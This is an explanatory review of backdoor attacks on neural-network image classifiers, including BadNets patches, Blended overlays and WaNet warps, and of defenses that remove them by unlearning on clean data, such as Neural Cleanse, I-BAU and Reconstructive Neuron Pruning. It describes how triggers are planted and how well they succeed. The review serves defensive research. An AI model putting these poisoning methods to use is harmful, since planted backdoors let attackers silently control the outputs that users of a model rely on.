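# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Unlearning on Clean Data

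## What a backdoor is and what it means to unlearn one with clean data

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network by altering some of its labeled training examples or by running the training on the owner's behalf. Inputs that carry the trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a transformation, get an output that the attacker chose, while all other inputs get the normal one. Most of the work described here is on image classification, where the attacker's choice is usually a single class, called the target label. An owner who tests the model on ordinary images sees good results and has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

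Removing a backdoor from a trained model is hard mainly because the defender does not know the trigger. One family of methods gets around this by starting with clean unlearning, in which the defender trains the model to get a small set of ordinary, trigger-free images wrong. Performance on normal inputs collapses, but the backdoor survives. Comparing the damaged model with the original, or trying to repair the damage, then helps the defender locate the parts of the network that respond to the trigger.

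### Planting a backdoor: a patch, an overlay and a warp

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped a small pattern on copies of a random fraction of the training images, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. This changed the network's weights but not the architecture the user had specified. When the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of handwritten digits, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. The backdoored network gave triggered digits the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

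Gu and his coauthors then tested American traffic signs with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. A network backdoored with a yellow square classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

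"BadNets" has since become the name for patch attacks in general. Later papers mostly test these attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 color images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger in these tests is typically a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image.

A patch is easy to see for anyone who looks through the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead mixed a second picture faintly into the whole image. If $x$ is the clean image and $k$ the attacker's pattern, the triggered image is

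$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. One of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, where a person might notice, and raise it when using the backdoor. The attack, now known as Blended, needs few poisoned examples: 115 of them, in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, could be enough for a success rate above 80%. The attacker in this scenario knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

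*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger and adds no content. To make the warp, Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid (4 by 4 in their experiments), interpolate them smoothly over the whole image, and shift the pixels accordingly. They apply the same warp to every triggered image. When they asked people to tell altered images from real ones, the participants misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test and at most 7.7% in the tests of four older triggers.

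Networks trained naively on warped images learned pixel-level artifacts instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easier to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which images distorted by other random warps keep their true label, so that only the chosen warp triggers the backdoor. This requires control of the training process, whereas BadNets and Blended need only poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned the target label to 99.55% of warped ones.

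### The defender, and how to score a defense

The defender starts with a trained model, whose weights they can read and change, and a small set of clean, correctly labeled examples called the defense data. They do not know the trigger or the target label, have none of the poisoned images, and did not control the training. This is the situation of someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository or paid an outside service to train one.

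The size of the defense data varies. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows 5%, or 2,500 images. Another assumption, stated explicitly in *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is that the defense data come from the same distribution as the training and test data. This may be optimistic for a downloaded model of uncertain origin.

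Two numbers describe the state of a model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. A good defense brings the ASR close to zero and costs little clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues also report a combined score, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

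Here $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defense causes. In their result for a model with a Blended backdoor, ASR falls from 99.92% to 2.61%, a drop of 0.9731, and clean accuracy falls from 93.47% to 91.61%, a drop of 0.0186. The rating is (0.9731 − 0.0186 + 1)/2, or about 97.7%.

A defense that changes nothing scores 50%, so a rating in the low fifties usually means that the backdoor is intact, not half removed. The formula also gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few people who deploy a model would accept without considering what the model is for. It is safer to read the clean accuracy and ASR before the combined rating.

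### Fine-tuning and pruning

The most obvious thing to do with a few clean images is to carry on training. In fine-tuning, the defender computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) on the defense data and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

with $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The hope is that enough ordinary training will overwrite the backdoor.

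Pruning is a blunter method, in which the defender sets the weights of chosen neurons, or of whole filters in a convolutional network, to zero. The idea comes partly from the traffic-sign experiment, in which Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that appeared to fire only when the trigger was present. If such neurons do nothing for clean images, a defender can look for neurons that stay inactive on clean data and prune them. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, does this and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage from pruning.

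Lin and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 5% of it as clean data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 91.31 / 57.13 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.78 / 96.11 | 93.17 / 99.26 |
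| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / 17.10 | 91.46 / 1.09 |

Fine-tuning removes almost all of the patch backdoor, part of the warp backdoor, and very little of the overlay backdoor (Blended). Fine-pruning works against the warp backdoor but fails against the patch and overlay backdoors. A defender who does not know which attack they face therefore cannot tell which method to use.

A common explanation, which Li and colleagues (2024) repeat, is that the neurons behind the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images, so training on clean images barely changes them. This fits the Blended row but fits the BadNets row poorly, since fine-tuning works very well there. If the explanation were right, we would also expect fine-pruning to work better than the table shows.

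### Two tasks in one set of weights

The reasoning behind clean unlearning starts from a particular picture of what a backdoored model has learned. The poisoned training set consists of clean examples $D_c$ and triggered examples $D_b$. Li and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, describe training on it as learning two tasks at once:

$$\min_{\theta=\theta_c\cup\theta_b}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x_c,y_c)\in D_c}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_c;\theta_c),\,y_c\big)}_{\text{clean task}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x_b,y_b)\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_b;\theta_b),\,y_b\big)}_{\text{backdoor task}}\Big]$$

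The left term is the average loss on clean images $x_c$ with their true labels $y_c$. The right term is the average loss on triggered images $x_b$, whose label $y_b$ is the attacker's target. The parameters $\theta_c$ serve the clean task, the parameters $\theta_b$ serve the backdoor task, and together they make up the whole network.

The split of the weights in this formula is a hypothesis about the trained network, since nobody divides the weights during training. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write the same sum with one undivided $\theta$, which is closer to what the optimizer does. The argument for the split is that attackers design backdoors to preserve clean accuracy, so the two tasks must be largely independent. This shows that the behaviors are independent, but not that separate neurons produce them.

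The 2023 paper acknowledges that $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$ may overlap, as does *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024), which starts from the same loss. The BadNets experiments also hint at overlap. Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of their supposed backdoor neurons by 20, then retrained the network on Swedish traffic signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, as they intended, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. The drop on clean signs would be surprising if those neurons had no part in handling clean images.

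If the two sets did not overlap, a defender could delete $\theta_b$ without losing any clean accuracy. The more they overlap, the more clean accuracy the defender loses by removing the backdoor, and the less precise any claim to have found "the backdoor neurons" becomes.

### Unlearning as training in reverse

If a model acquires a task by lowering its loss on examples of that task, it should lose the task when someone raises the loss on the same examples. The procedure is gradient ascent, which is fine-tuning with the sign of the update flipped:

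$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

What the model loses depends on the examples. Clean unlearning uses the defense data $D_d$, with their correct labels:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Poison unlearning, in its plainest form, uses triggered images with the target label:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_b,y_b)\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_b;\theta),\,y_b\big)$$

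The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label. It has no upper limit, so the defender has to choose when to stop the ascent. Lin and colleagues stop clean unlearning once clean accuracy falls to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing with ten classes. They stop poison unlearning when the ASR reaches about the same level.

According to the slides for Lin and colleagues' conference talk, poison unlearning lowers the ASR with little effect on clean accuracy, while clean unlearning lowers clean accuracy with little effect on the ASR. A defender would prefer poison unlearning, but it requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have.

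Poison unlearning also has its own weakness, which Chapagain and colleagues call trigger shifting: the trigger can still cause errors, but with a different wrong class. They explain this from the gradient. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for a triggered input, and let $y^*$ be the target label. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's raw score for a class is $p_{y^*}-1$ for the target and $p_k$ for every other class. Ascent therefore lowers the target's score and raises all the others, without singling out the true class. The ASR does not detect trigger shifting because it counts only inputs classified as the original target label.

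Clean unlearning alone is not a defense. If a model backdoored with the Blended attack dropped from 93.47% clean accuracy to 10% and kept its attack success rate (ASR), its defense effectiveness rating (DER) would be about 8%, compared with 50% for doing nothing. The backdoor survives for much the same reason that it often survives fine-tuning. No triggered image enters the loss, so nothing in the procedure acts directly on the model's response to the trigger. Some of the remaining ASR may not depend on the trigger, since Li and colleagues report that the unlearned model tends to assign the target label to clean images as well.

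So the removal has to come from whatever the defender does next. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, the method of the 2023 paper, follows the unlearning with a recovery step on the same clean images and then prunes. Li and colleagues tried leaving steps out, with these results on a BadNets model:

- Pruning straight after unlearning, with no recovery, brought the ASR to 0 but left clean accuracy at 40.5%.
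- Recovery with no unlearning before it kept clean accuracy at 93.39% and the ASR at 100%.
- The full sequence gave 92.22% and 0.20%.

Unlearning is a necessary step in these methods because it shows where to cut. Min and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool. They record how far the weights in the last layer moved during unlearning, then restore the original weights. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and the method of Lin and colleagues also make their cuts in the original backdoored model, so the final model doesn't use the unlearned weights. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) accordingly classifies clean unlearning with methods that first identify backdoor neurons and then prune or fine-tune them, separately from methods that rely only on improved fine-tuning.

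### Procedures that are easy to mistake for clean unlearning

"Backdoor removal with only clean data" is a common description in this literature and covers at least three different procedures. One is clean unlearning, which raises the loss on clean images. Another is ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers the loss on the same images to repair the model directly.

The remaining procedure reconstructs a trigger. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, for example, use clean images to search for a change to the input that acts like a trigger, and the defender then trains the model to ignore that change. This is poison unlearning, even though the defender starts with only clean data, because the model unlearns its response to triggered images, even if the trigger is a substitute. Its success depends on how well the reconstructed trigger matches the real one, whereas clean unlearning does not require guessing the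 trigger.

The word "unlearning" can also be confusing because, outside backdoor research, machine unlearning usually means deleting data, such as when a person asks a company to remove their photographs from a trained model. *Illuminating the Black Box* (2025) gives the standard description, which is removing the influence of particular training samples without retraining from scratch. The model should behave as if it had never been trained on those samples and otherwise work as before. According to the same paper, naive gradient ascent often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it should have kept.

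In clean unlearning, that loss is the purpose. The defender does not want to delete the 500 clean images and will normally use them again soon afterwards to restore or fine-tune the model. A low ASR at the end also does not show whether the influence of the poisoned training samples is gone in the sense that a deletion request would require.

Even a search for the exact phrase "clean unlearning" can return work on attacks. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) uses the phrase for the basis of an attack, in which making a model forget clean samples activates the backdoor.

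## Why defenders first tried to unlearn the trigger

Poison unlearning needs triggered images, and the early methods all used substitutes for them. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried reconstructing the trigger from the model, picking out training images that likely contained it, and training against the most damaging perturbation they could find.

### Neural Cleanse: reconstruct the trigger, then train it away

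Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) observed in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor gives every image a shortcut to the target label. The smallest change that pushes all images into that class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while pushing them all into any other class should take a much larger change.

They describe a candidate trigger by a mask $m$, which sets how far each pixel is overwritten on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colors. The altered image is $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the defender uses clean images to solve

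$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is small when the altered images are classified as $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images are classified as $y_t$. They then compare the masks using an index of distance from the median size, and flag any class whose mask is abnormally small, with an index above 2. Their six backdoored models all scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2.

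To remove the backdoor, the defenders took 10% of the original training data (all of it for the smallest dataset), stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one epoch, or one pass through the data. This form of poison unlearning uses only ordinary gradient descent. One advantage over gradient ascent away from the target label is that each stamped image has its true label, which gives the training a correct answer to move toward and makes trigger shifting less of a worry.

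Wang and colleagues compared this with training against the real trigger and with training on clean images only. The figures are attack success rates in percent. The first four models have BadNets patches. The last two are face-recognition models with a "Trojan" backdoor, whose trigger the attacker designs to strongly activate particular neurons.

| Model | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
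|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reconstructed trigger works nearly as well as the real one, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. Clean images alone can do more against a patch backdoor than the 2019 results in the last column suggest. Those results show little effect, but fine-tuning on clean data worked well against BadNets in later tests by Lin and colleagues. The networks and datasets differ, but a single epoch may also have been too little training.

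The reconstructed trigger does not have to look like the real one for unlearning to work. For Trojan Square, the search found a mask about a tenth the size of the real one, in a different part of the image, and training against it still worked. Pruning depended more on an accurate reconstruction. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

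The search depends on the trigger being small and on the attacker targeting few classes. On traffic signs (32 by 32 pixels, 43 classes), detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, and it became very difficult once more than eight classes had their own triggers. An overlay that covers the whole image is also a problem for a method that looks for small masks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, Neural Cleanse left the clean accuracy and ASR of a model with a Blended backdoor unchanged, presumably because it flagged no class. Researchers have since also run Neural Cleanse on exposed models, which have lost their clean accuracy through clean unlearning.

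### Anti-Backdoor Learning: catch the images that the model learns too fast

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, put the defender in a different position. Here the defender runs the training and has the whole poisoned dataset, but doesn't know which images are poisoned or how many there are. The paper already contains the two-task loss that the 2023 work on Reconstructive Neuron Pruning uses, and it proposes flipping the sign of the backdoor term:

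$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Unlearning the trigger lowers the loss on clean images and raises it on the triggered images, $D_b$. But the defender doesn't know which images belong to $D_b$.

The way in is that a trigger is easy to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks and found that the loss on triggered images always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. Simply filtering out low-loss images early on doesn't work well, however, because some triggered images keep a high loss for a while and many clean ones soon reach a low one. So for the first 20 of 100 epochs they widen the gap with a modified loss:

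$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\,\big],\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and gradient ascent raises it again. The loss on clean images stays near 0.5, while the loss on triggered images falls so fast that it ends up well below. At epoch 20, the defender takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as $D_b$ and trains with the first formula for the remaining 80 epochs.

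With 10% of the data poisoned, at least nine-tenths of the triggered images remain in the supposedly clean set, where they continue to reinforce the backdoor. The method still lowered the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 7.69%, from 97.73% under ordinary training, and slightly raised average clean accuracy, from 83.55% to 84.76%. Li and colleagues argue that this works because every triggered image relies on the same link between the trigger and one class, so breaking the link for a few images breaks it for the rest. Even with half the training set poisoned, the ASR for BadNets was 4.98%. At 70% poisoning, the method failed against several attacks, and the ASR for the Blended attack was 62.28%.

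Blended was also among the harder attacks to remove at the normal poisoning rate, still succeeding 16.23% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that its faint overlay resembles natural features of photographs, which makes the poisoned images harder to isolate and the overlay harder to unlearn.

### I-BAU: train against the worst disturbance

Someone who downloads a finished model can't watch its training loss. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, returned to that defender, who has the model and a few clean images. Their method, I-BAU, solves

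$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step searches for one disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that makes the model as wrong as possible when added to every clean image. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the disturbed images their correct labels. The disturbance resembles a trigger because it is the same for all images. Ordinary adversarial training, which hardens a model against small malicious changes to its inputs, computes a separate disturbance for each image. The defender doesn't know the target label, so the search only has to push images away from their true class.

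The obvious way to solve this is to alternate, finding $\delta$, updating the weights as if $\delta$ were fixed, and starting again. Zeng and colleagues tried it 20 times and got erratic results. The trouble is that the best $\delta$ moves when the weights move. Writing $H$ for the average loss above, the full gradient is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}.$$

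Alternating training keeps only the first term, which would be justified if the search always found the exact worst case. In practice the search stops before reaching it, so I-BAU also estimates the second term, hence the "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title.

I-BAU drew attention for its results with very little data. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan watermark backdoor, it lowered the ASR from 99.96% to 4.00% using 100 clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%, which Zeng and colleagues consider acceptable, though eight points is a lot for many uses. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.92% with the same 100 images. One competing method matched I-BAU on ASR but cut clean accuracy to 36.14%. These figures all come from one attack on one dataset.

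I-BAU performed poorly when Lin and colleagues ran it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It failed on all seven attacks, leaving an average ASR of 86.17% and a lowest ASR of 72.98%. On the BadNets model it left 97.36%, while plain fine-tuning left 0.09%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the large number of classes. That may be right, but I-BAU had done well on 43 classes of traffic signs in the original paper, and the later tests also used a different network and settings recommended by a benchmark. The results reported here do not separate the effects of these factors.

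### Why I-BAU counts as poison unlearning

I-BAU and clean unlearning both maximize the loss on clean images with their correct labels. Clean unlearning does this by changing only the weights $\theta$, whereas I-BAU's inner search changes only the images. I-BAU then updates the weights to lower the loss.

Lin and colleagues class I-BAU as poison unlearning because the disturbed images stand in for poisoned data. The defender never deliberately makes the model worse on ordinary images. This classification shows where the method can go wrong. If the search finds a $\delta$ that hurts the model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, the training repairs a different weakness.

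However, $\delta$ doesn't have to copy the trigger. In CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, I-BAU reduced WaNet's ASR from 89.73% to 5.21%, even though WaNet warps the image rather than adding a fixed pattern to it.

### When the defender has the real poisoned data

All this effort assumes that the main obstacle is the lack of triggered images. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) removed that obstacle. They gave the complete set of poisoned samples to eight algorithms designed to delete data from trained models. None could undo every attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and how well an algorithm did depended on the task.

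The attacks on image classifiers either lowered overall accuracy or caused errors on chosen test images. They used no trigger, so they were not backdoors in the sense used here. The backdoor test used language models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with a word such as "Disney" as the trigger.

Their most revealing test used poison that does no visible harm. They added random noise $\xi$ of strength $\varepsilon$ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each original image and measured how well it lined up with the noise:

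$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

For a model never trained on the noise, these values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Training on the noisy images raises the mean, and perfect unlearning would return it to zero. The test can therefore detect leftover influence in a model whose predictions look entirely normal, which ASR cannot do.

*MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, found that how well they removed poison varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, again assuming the owner had already identified the poisoned data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", treats poisoning as a useful test because the harm lies in indirect behavior, so a model can't pass just by no longer reproducing specific outputs. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if the owner finds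 only some of the poison, even retraining from scratch fails, because the remaining poison puts the trigger back.

Anti-Backdoor Learning succeeded with 1% of the data, but in a quite different setting from these failures. It trains on the whole dataset for another 80 epochs while it unlearns, and its attacks all have a target class that gradient ascent can work against. Deletion algorithms are meant to take much less computation than retraining, and several of the attacks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper have no trigger.

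### What complete unlearning would require

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked what an unlearning step would have to do to remove a backdoor entirely. They treated the model as learning the clean task, the backdoor task and the unlearning task in sequence. Catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases an earlier one, is normally a problem, but here the defender wants the unlearning task to erase the backdoor without erasing the clean task.

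Their definition of complete unlearning compares the repaired model $f_u$ with a model $f_c$ that learned only the clean task. The two must agree on clean inputs and on triggered ones:

$$f_u(X_c)=f_c(X_c),\qquad f_u(X_b)=f_c(X_b)$$

This is stricter than requiring a low ASR. A model with trigger shifting would fail because it would still misclassify triggered images, and a model that had lost clean accuracy would fail too.

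From this they derive a condition on the images $x_u$ used for unlearning. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean task and $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor task. Then

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u)\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_u)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0).$$

The unlearning should move the weights opposite to the direction the backdoor moved them, and at right angles to the direction of the clean task. Zhu and colleagues translate this into a requirement on the images. The substitute $x_u$ must behave like a genuine triggered image, so that the backdoored model gives it the target label while a clean model still gives it the true one. I-BAU's search doesn't impose this requirement. It accepts any perturbation that raises the loss, including one that sends images to some other class or obscures their content.

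The derivation holds for a simplified, linear model of how networks train, and it assumes that the clean and backdoor tasks are close to independent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks entangle the two. Their experiments are more convincing. They fine-tuned models that three recent defenses had cleaned to a low ASR, using a few epochs of data with a small number of poisoned samples. In most cases the ASR went back above 80%, whereas the same fine-tuning had little effect on the ASR of models that had never had a backdoor. Lin and colleagues classify two of the three defenses, BTI-DBF and SAU, as poison unlearning, so targeting the trigger evidently does not guarantee removing it.

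### Why clean unlearning came later

Lin and colleagues called clean unlearning "under-explored" in 2024. Their review of earlier work lists six poison unlearning methods, including the three described above, but only one clean unlearning method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning from 2023. They don't explain why so few people had tried clean unlearning.

The earlier papers state some objections to working without a trigger, but direct them at other methods. Zeng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and pruning balance accuracy and robustness poorly because they take no account of what the trigger might be. In Wang and colleagues' results, shown in the table above, training on clean images alone left every BadNets backdoor above 93%. Li and colleagues came close to the effect of clean unlearning by accident in their 2021 paper. When they isolated a larger share of the training data, they applied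 gradient ascent to more clean images, and clean accuracy fell. They reported this as a drawback to minimize.

The other likely reasons are inferences. The most obvious is that clean unlearning destroys the clean accuracy a defender is trying to protect, and under Zhu and colleagues' conditions it moves the weights in exactly the wrong direction. This objection is much weaker when the damaged model is used only as a diagnostic, but it still applies. On Tiny ImageNet, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning brought the average ASR to 0.02% but also cut clean accuracy from 56.22% to 32.24%.

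Gradient ascent is also awkward to run, because the loss can rise without limit. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both finish by lowering a loss, which is familiar and fairly stable. Anti-Backdoor Learning does use ascent, but only on 1% of the data, while the other 99% keeps the model from changing too much. Clean unlearning uses ascent without any such data to stabilize the model.

Defenders probably started with the trigger mainly because clean unlearning has no obvious link to the backdoor. Training against a trigger should weaken the model's response to it, but it is much less obvious that making a model forget what a cat looks like should reveal anything about a white square in the corner of an image. Evidence of a connection came only in 2024, when Lin and colleagues reported a correlation between the weight changes in clean and poison unlearning, which they say they were the first to find.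 Neural Cleanse, meanwhile, gave defenders an assessment of whether the model had a backdoor, the likely target label and a picture of the trigger to inspect.

The idea of applying gradient ascent directly to clean images seems to have taken time to occur even to the researchers best placed to have it. In 2021, the Anti-Backdoor Learning team briefly considered a defender with only a finished model and some clean images. They suggested reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse and applying gradient ascent to that. Two years later, all six of them and a new coauthor published Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which uses the clean images themselves.

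Calling clean unlearning "under-explored" is less accurate than it once was. In 2024, Lin and colleagues and Min and colleagues built methods on it, and *Expose Before You Defend* presented another. By 2025, at least one paper's classification of defenses included it. It still looks like a minority approach. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues sorted defenses that repair a trained model into trigger synthesis, model reconstruction and adversarial unlearning, without a separate category for clean unlearning.

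Recent work still starts with the trigger. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) look for the target class by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, toward each class in turn. A class is suspect if the model can reach it with an unusually small change that aligns well with its existing weights. They run this check once on clean images and once on images synthesized from the model. Across 89 backdoored models, the two checks picked the same class 69.7% of the time, and that class was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When the checks disagreed, the defender had to keep about two candidate classes, and the correct one was among them only 63.0% of the time.

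Arazzi and Nocera then use a method close to Neural Cleanse. They reconstruct a small mask and pattern for the suspected class, stamp the pattern on clean images with their true labels, and train the adapter to ignore it. If the search returns a large, diffuse mask, as it may when the trigger is a warp, they discard the reconstruction and briefly fine-tune on clean data instead.

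## Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: unlearn, recover, prune

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which Li and colleagues presented in 2023, uses clean unlearning as a defense in three steps. The defender first makes the model unlearn a few hundred clean images until it loses its accuracy, then tries to restore the accuracy only by scaling down filters. Filters that end up far below full strength are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and the defender prunes them from the original backdoored model.

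### The three steps

The first step is clean unlearning as defined earlier, $\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)$, which here updates every weight in the network. The defender stops once accuracy on the defense images is near chance, and $\hat\theta$ denotes the resulting weights.

In the second step the defender freezes $\hat\theta$ and attaches one number to each filter. A filter in a convolutional network is a small block of weights that slides across the image and produces one map of activations. Its number, $m_k$, starts at 1 (full strength) and can go as low as 0 (off). The defender now lowers the loss on the same images by adjusting only these numbers:

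$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of filters, and $m\odot\hat\theta$ means that $m_k$ multiplies all the weights of filter $k$. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one mask value is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m_k}=\big\langle\hat\theta_k,\ \nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal{L}\big\rangle,$$

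with the gradient on the right taken at the masked weights. If the slope is positive, weakening the filter helps with clean images, and $m_k$ falls. If it is negative, $m_k$ would rise, but it can't go above 1. So this step can weaken a filter or leave it alone, and it can never teach a filter anything new.

For the third step the defender throws $\hat\theta$ away and returns to the original weights $\theta$. Every filter with a mask value at or below a threshold $\tau$ goes to zero, and the rest stay exactly as they were:

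$$\theta_k\leftarrow 0\quad\text{if } m_k\le\tau$$

The defender can also prune a fixed share of the filters instead of choosing a threshold.

The slope formula also explains why, in the earlier ablation, recovery without unlearning left a BadNets model with an ASR of 100%. A backdoored model already classifies nearly all the defense images correctly, so the loss is low, its gradient is close to zero, and the mask values hardly move from 1. The defender has to unlearn first to raise the loss, so that recovery can reduce it by changing the mask.

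### Why the repair should single out the backdoor

The backdoor survives the ascent, and the exposed model tends to predict the target label even when no trigger is present. Li and colleagues argue that for the model to classify clean images correctly again, the mask has to suppress the filters that cause this tendency, which should be the backdoor filters.

The evidence for the lean is too limited to support the argument. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Li and colleagues support it with feature maps, which show what the filters respond to, and do not validate it across diverse settings.

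*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), a paper on cleaning models without any data, supports the other half of the argument, that the backdoor survives the ascent. It compares unlearning on clean images with unlearning on random noise. Clean unlearning lowered only the clean accuracy. Noise lowered both clean accuracy and ASR over the first few steps, but after more steps both procedures ended with low accuracy and a high ASR. However, a high ASR shows only that the model still assigns triggered images to the target label. It doesn't show that clean images drift there too, which the recovery step depends on.

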